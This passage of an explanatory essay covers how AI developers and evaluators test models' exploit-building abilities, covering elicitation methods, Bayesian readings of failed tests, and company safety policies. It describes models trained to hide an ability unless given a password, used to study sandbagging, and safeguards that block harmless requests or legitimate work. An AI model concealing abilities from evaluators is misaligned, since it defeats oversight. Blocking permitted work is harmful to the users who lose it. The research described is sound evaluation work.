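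After ten passes through the training data, the model solved more of the training puzzles in one attempt, but its answers became less varied and it solved fewer puzzles when given many attempts. Fine-tuning can therefore raise a model's score on a test that allows one attempt and lower it on a test that allows many.

This method needs successful runs to train on, so for an agent that has never built a primitive, a tester would have to use easier bugs or another source of examples. If the examples come from a stronger model, it is harder to tell whether the training revealed a skill the agent already had or taught it a new one.

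OpenAI ran a much more expensive test before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as good at hacking as possible, assuming an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model on 264 security challenges, some of them on memory bugs. They used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

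The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below those of OpenAI's o3. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to imitate successful runs by an o3 precursor, and tried a scaffold that proposed several actions at each step and picked one. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

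More attempts would have raised the solve rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that this many attempts would be practical for an attacker searching open-source code in private, but probably not for one trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The failures don't quite support the conclusion that the model lacked the skill and that even expert training couldn't supply it. Most were general problems with working as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and dropping promising approaches too soon. A better scaffold might have prevented some of these. Wallace and colleagues say that theirs was simple and that other groups had benefited from more elaborate ones. Their training set was also small and contained no previously unknown bugs in real software. And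 gpt-oss had already had a lot of training as an agent before the experiment, so this kind of training may have had little left to bring out.

Redwood Research gives other reasons why fine-tuning can fail to reveal an ability. A model may do a task best in a way no human would, so training it to copy human demonstrations could make it worse at the task. The model may also need more examples than the tester has.

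One check is to try the training method on a model known to have the ability. Hofstätter and colleagues made models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover it without the password. With the simpler locked models, many methods worked on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. A tester could similarly lock the exploit skill of a model that has it and see whether the planned training restores it. If it doesn't, the same training's failure to improve another model is little evidence that the other model lacks the skill.

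*Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) reports strong cyber ability in open models after training on 164,269 checked runs, but a gain from that much training data is weak evidence of what the models could do beforehand.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

On July 16, 2025, AISI published a summary of a protocol for experiments of this kind. Its Science of Evaluations team had spent two months standardising how AISI's groups run them, because methods were inconsistent and results from one model or task often didn't carry over to another. The protocol is a checklist. It asks researchers to:

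- choose a suitable baseline;
- decide what type of analysis they will do;
- run a small pilot study;
- deal properly with differences between the tasks they develop on and the tasks they test on;
- prevent data from the test tasks from leaking into development;
- report results in a standard format, including changes that didn't help.

Because of the two points about data, testers need held-out tasks that they don't use during development. Wei and colleagues, for example, developed on 54 puzzles and kept 36 for testing. For exploits, holding out individual bugs may not be enough, because several bugs in the same part of a kernel can call for nearly the same technique. Holding out a whole part of the kernel would be safer.

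The rule about reporting negative results is especially useful for exploit tests. If a team tries ten scaffolds and publishes only the one that helped, readers can't tell whether that scaffold improved the agent's performance or the result was chance. Leaving out the nine failures also hides the main evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

AISI's checklist also covers building prompts and scaffolds, including fixing obvious failures, providing suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that will change with experience.

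The protocol is meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so a tester can improve the prompt, tools and budget all at once and report the best score. To find out why the model failed before, the tester also has to test the changes separately.

### The smallest test that would settle a failure

Suppose a model has failed to build a primitive from a particular bug. Before investigating why, the tester needs to know that the bug is exploitable, and should develop the better scaffold on other bugs. Ideally, another model has already exploited this bug in that scaffold, which would show that the setup works.

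1. Give the model the better scaffold and ten times the tokens together, and run it up to 29 times. One genuine success shows that the skill isn't missing. If all 29 runs fail, a success rate above about 10% in this setup is unlikely.
2. If the model succeeded, run the original test again 29 times, then do the same with only the better scaffold and with only the extra tokens. These runs show whether one change was enough, whether the model needed both, or whether the first failure was bad luck.
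3. If the model never succeeded, keep the generous setup and hand over a trigger with no hints about memory layout. If it still fails, add a correct description of the layout.
4. If it fails even then, take the point where its runs go wrong and ask it directly what the next write will do to memory. Repeated wrong answers with a correct map would make missing skill the best explanation.

Starting with both changes makes sense because it gives the best chance of seeing a success. With the success rates in the invented example, 29 runs with both changes would almost certainly include a success. The same number of runs with only the better scaffold would have a 56% chance of including none, and a tester who began there might give up too early. The main risk is that a change does harm, as coaching may have done to Gemini, so the pilot study should check that the new scaffold doesn't lower the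 model's score on easier bugs.

A tester who only wants to know whether the model lacks the skill can stop at the first success. An average run of Claude Opus 4.7 in ExploitBench cost about $30, so a run with ten times the tokens might cost $300. At a success rate of 30%, the first success would take three or four runs on average and cost about $1,000. If all 29 runs failed, they would cost about $8,700, not much less than the $10,000 Google offers for a working V8 exploit. Few testers will pay that for every bug the model fails to exploit. They could instead take a group of similar bugs, run each one once or twice in every setup, and compare the total successes. This would show why the model tends to fail on that group, but not why it failed on any particular bug.

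## What a failed test can show about a danger threshold

AI companies use exploit tests partly to decide how closely to guard a new model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as filters, identity checks on users or better security for the model's weights. A model that builds an exploit in a test demonstrates the ability directly. If it builds none, how confidently testers can infer that it lacks the ability depends on how likely the test is to detect the ability in a model that has it.

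### How much a failure should change one's mind

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has the ability a threshold describes. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be capable. A test that catches 90% of capable models would miss 30, and all 700 incapable models would also fail. A model that fails therefore has a 30 in 730 chance, or about 4%, of being capable. If the test catches only 30% of capable models, it misses 210, and the chance rises to 210 in 910, or about 23%.

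This is Bayes' rule. If p is the chance before the test and c is the share of capable models that the test catches, then

P(capable after a failure) = p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p)]

| Test catches | Start at 10% | Start at 30% | Start at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of capable models | 7% | 23% | 62% |
| 60% | 4% | 15% | 48% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |

The last column is the realistic one for a company whose previous model came close to the threshold. For that company, a model that fails the test still has almost a one in five chance of being capable, even if the test catches 90% of capable models.

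The table assumes that no incapable model ever passes. If 1% of them pass, through cheating or a grading fault, a pass raises the chance that a model is capable from 30% to 97% with the better test in the example and to 93% with the worse one. A pass is then strong evidence even from a test that most capable models fail. But if 10% of incapable models pass, a pass on the worse test raises the chance to only 56%, so testers have to audit successes as well as failures.

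Nobody seems to have measured c for an exploit test. In repeated runs of KEX-bench, GPT-5.4 solved only about half as many Linux tasks in one attempt as in five, which gives a rough idea of c for single tasks. A whole benchmark should detect a capable model more reliably, because such a model is unlikely to fail every task by chance. But a missing tool or a low token limit can cause failures on all the tasks, and then 898 failures may be little better as evidence than a handful.

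If two tests each detect 30% of capable models and miss the others for unrelated reasons, together they detect 51%, and failing both lowers the chance that a model is capable from 30% to 17%. The second test adds much less if both use the same scaffold and token limit, because they will tend to miss the same models.

A developer could estimate c by running the planned test, with the same limits, on models that have already shown the ability elsewhere. The estimate would probably be too high, because a model far above the threshold is easier to catch than one just over it.

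### When the test is easier than the threshold

Success on a test proves that a model has reached a threshold only if the test is at least as hard as the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical by developing working exploits for unknown bugs in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. ExploitGym is much easier, with known bugs, ready-made triggers and disabled defences, so an agent can do well on it and still be far from Critical.

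Failing an easier test can be more informative than passing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, even though passing them doesn't establish that it has. A model that can't exploit a known bug with the defences off very probably can't exploit unknown bugs with them on. But this inference holds only if the model really can't do the easier task, so it still matters how often the test detects an ability the model has.

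Easy tests also can't rule out dangerous capability once models pass them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, the company considered those tests useless.

Many thresholds can also be met in more than one way. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, or by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. An agent that breaks into networks with stolen passwords could qualify without ever building a memory primitive. In late 2025 OpenAI said that High also covers models that meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. An agent that builds a limited primitive and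 then gets stuck fails the ExploitGym task, but it may still save a human expert days of work.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out what a developer would need in order to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber ability. The developer starts with risk models, which describe how someone could cause harm, then derives test tasks from them, defines the settings for those tasks, and finally adds the results. A failed exploit test supplies only the results, so the developer still has to defend the choice of tasks and settings.

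### What each explanation means for the judgement

If the model lacks the skill, the developer can rely on the failed test until the model changes. An attacker who can only send prompts can't make up for the missing skill with a better debugger or more money. In its policy, OpenAI makes a similar assumption about derived models. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. But deciding to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model can require a new assessment, because outsiders could then change the model.

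A correct finding that models lack the skill to build exploits can be out of date within months, because a more capable model may come soon. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at autonomous exploit development at almost zero, but Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded many times in the same Firefox experiment. Progress was also fast within the Opus line. In Anthropic's work on 18 Firefox patches, Opus 4.5 produced working PoCs for two and Opus 4.8 for 11.

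If weak scaffolding caused the failure, the judgement that the model is below the danger threshold can become wrong without a new model. Anyone who publishes a better exploit scaffold gives its users an ability that the developer's test missed. Weak scaffolding seems to have caused about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in OpenCode. A developer that keeps the weights private can respond by adding filters or restricting access. It can't do so once the weights are public, so a failed test should have to meet a higher standard before an open release.

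If the budget was too small, the failure shows only that success needs a larger budget than the test allowed. It leaves open how much the exploit would cost and which attackers could afford it. The budget can also determine whether a model reaches a danger threshold. AISI's hypothetical model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and perhaps 30% at 50 million. If a developer had set the threshold at 20% beforehand, the model would fall far below it in the small test, but would cross it at about 14 million tokens if the score rose steadily with each doubling of the budget.

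AISI paid roughly $10 a run, so almost any attacker can afford the larger budget. Most hobbyists couldn't afford an exploit that took $10,000 worth of runs, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency could. A failed test can therefore support the claim that an agent is not dangerous in the hands of hobbyists without showing whether it is dangerous in the hands of an intelligence agency.

Prices also fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the June price of both models as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November price of their successors as $8 and $40. Efficiency can matter more than the price per token. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model matched or exceeded Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly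 half the cost per task. Four such halvings would reduce the cost of a $16,000 exploit to $1,000. A judgement based on price should therefore give a date, just as one based on missing skill should name the model.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most specific cyber thresholds among the company policies discussed here. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the policy's demanding elicitation rules, testers should aim to match what the attackers in the company's risk scenarios could get out of the model. They should use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should adapt the tests to that, for example by fine-tuning the model.

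OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Before release, it runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If no score is that high, the internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the danger threshold and recommend no further action. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with treating the results as a lower bound, because the model's true capability could still be above the threshold. The group can ask for deeper research, including work by human experts, but the policy's rules on measurement set no minimum number of tokens or attempts.

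The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, is more cautious on this point. Its top two cyber tiers closely follow High and Critical. It calls for safety margins and says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because the company couldn't rule it out.

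The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. It has no row for cyber attacks, so no exploit test can place a Claude model above or below a cyber threshold in that policy. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework.

The original 2023 version of Anthropic's policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general duties to match the effort of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. Both reasons are fair, but it is much harder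 for outsiders to check whether a company matched an imagined adversary's effort than whether it used 1% of its compute.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one of seven company policies with commitments on elicitation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies that sign the EU code must set clear, measurable thresholds for each risk they identify and explain how these guide their decisions, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A framework document from METR (2025) illustrates what this could mean for testing. It requires appropriate safety margins and state-of-the-art elicitation, so that a company doesn't underestimate its model. These requirements don't specify whether three attempts at 3 million tokens each are enough for a browser exploit.

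*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says that every member company's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be hard.

### How developers have used exploit tests

OpenAI's clearest cyber judgement rests on successes. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security and paused any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

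By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Besides the full score on ExploitBench, it cited tests led by human experts. In one, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In another, it combined several unknown bugs to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. These tests match the threshold's wording much more closely than ExploitBench does, because Astra had to find the bugs itself. But one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to use some judgement.

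The text of the September announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or the token limits behind these results. Those details would matter a great deal if the result were a failure, but for a success they matter little except for working out what the exploits cost.

OpenAI assessed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. The August announcement states this in one sentence, without scores or limits. The model's low score on the newer V8 bugs, which OpenAI published later, is consistent with that assessment. But the turn limit distorted at least one score on that test, and readers need to know about such distortions before accepting a low score as evidence.

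Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports four cyber tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox 147 test, and OSS-Fuzz, which grades how severe a crash the model can cause in open-source programs. These tests and the scaling-policy thresholds are in separate chapters. Anthropic uses the tests to help decide how strict the safeguards should be, and it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at cyber tasks. It did not use a failed exploit test to argue that the model was safe to release without cyber safeguards.

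In the same document, Anthropic calls the result of a test of political influence campaigns inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger, but the model may have reached the top of the test's scale, and the people it tried to influence were simulated. A tester could also call an exploit test inconclusive if it stopped while the success rate was still rising.

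In an example from biology, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, had not reached its threshold for novel weapons. The system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes an exercise in which experts worked on difficult scenarios with the model's help. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and they reported significant problems that came partly from the product and its tools. The short time and poor tools may therefore have lowered the scores, but the model's errors of judgement also lowered them.

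Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic didn't say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, a reader can't tell how far short the model fell, or whether any result would have counted as a pass.

For exploit tests, some of the best reporting is in research papers. The work on 18 Firefox patches gives the number of trials and the token limit, so readers can judge how much weight to give a failure. AISI wants all evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Some do, but in March 2026 AISI found the practice wasn't yet consistent.

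### Margins, curves, retests and assumptions

One way to allow for a test that may have missed something is to keep a safety margin, which means acting before the score reaches the danger threshold. With a model like AISI's hypothetical one, a developer who worries about a 30% success rate has to act when a small-budget test shows 5%. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy allowed release if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold, but didn't specify the distance. Margins also don't work well with all-or-nothing scores. If a model builds no exploits, multiplying its score by six still gives zero. A graded test such as ExploitBench is more useful here because it counts partial progress.

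The margin also shrinks as models improve. AISI found that, over the past year, the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete rose about 60% faster when it tested them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Suppose a developer estimates from low-token tests that its models will reach a threshold in eight months. If the real trend is 60% steeper, they will reach it in five months.

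Publishing a capability curve is especially useful for detecting too small a budget, because it shows whether the score was still rising when the test ended. A flat curve suggests that more tokens in the same setup won't help, but it doesn't rule out weak scaffolding, since the agent may lack a tool it needs. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which more compute stops extending what a model can do, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

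Retesting a model can account for changes in scaffolds and prices after its release. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of improvements made after training. The interval had been three months, which left too little time for thorough tests. A fixed interval is easier to enforce than "as needed", but a good public scaffold could appear the day after a test. It is probably best to test on a regular schedule and again whenever someone shows a large gain on the same model.

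The most cautious remedy is to assume that the ability is present. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach the High level. Axios reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that the score of OpenAI's models on one set of security puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. OpenAI also linked the growing ability to the models' capacity to work alone for longer, which makes brute-force attacks easier. It first treated a model as High in February 2026. A developer who makes this assumption no longer relies on a failed test, whether the agent failed because of missing skill, weak scaffolding or too small a test budget.

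### The case against too much caution

If the developer from the first example, who starts at 30%, assumed the ability was present, it would be wrong 70% of the time, and users would bear some of the consequences. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and sent some queries to a weaker model. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the requests they caught were harmless. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that don't seem related to security. Astra was capable by OpenAI's account, so this wasn't a false alarm, but the same restrictions on an incapable model would have disrupted users' work with no benefit.

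Caution by one company may also achieve little if others don't follow. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument suits any company that wants to keep going, and it is stronger against long pauses than against filters.

Whether safeguards are worth their cost depends on the chance that the model is capable:

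add safeguards if P(capable) × (harm they would prevent) > (cost of the safeguards)

If the harm from a model past the danger threshold would be ten times the cost of safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is past the threshold is above 10%. If a model fails a test that catches 90% of such models, that chance is 4%, and the developer can leave the safeguards out. If the test catches only 30%, the chance is 23%, and the developer should add them even though they would be unnecessary 77% of the time. A poor test therefore makes the developer pay for safeguards that are often unnecessary, and it also increases the risk to everyone else.

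Improving the test is often the cheaper option. Running all 898 ExploitGym tasks five times with GPT-5.5, at an average of about $35 a run, would cost roughly $155,000. Many university groups could not afford that, but it is a small expense for a company deciding whether to delay a frontier model by several weeks.

Testers should limit the budget they give an agent, since a success that took an enormous budget might not indicate any real danger. An attacker who has to spend $1 million on tokens for one exploit could hire human specialists instead. OpenAI's policy accounts for this by tracking an ability only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same attackers couldn't already cause it at that scale or for that cost without frontier AI.

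The test budget should sometimes exceed the price of a specialist, because some attackers would pay more for an exploit from a model than for the same exploit from a person. There are few exploit developers, many of them won't work for criminals, and hiring one creates a witness. An attacker can also run 1,000 copies of a model at once and use a finished exploit against many victims. The budget should go up to the most that the attackers in the risk scenario would plausibly pay, since spending beyond that could only reveal an ability that none of them would use.
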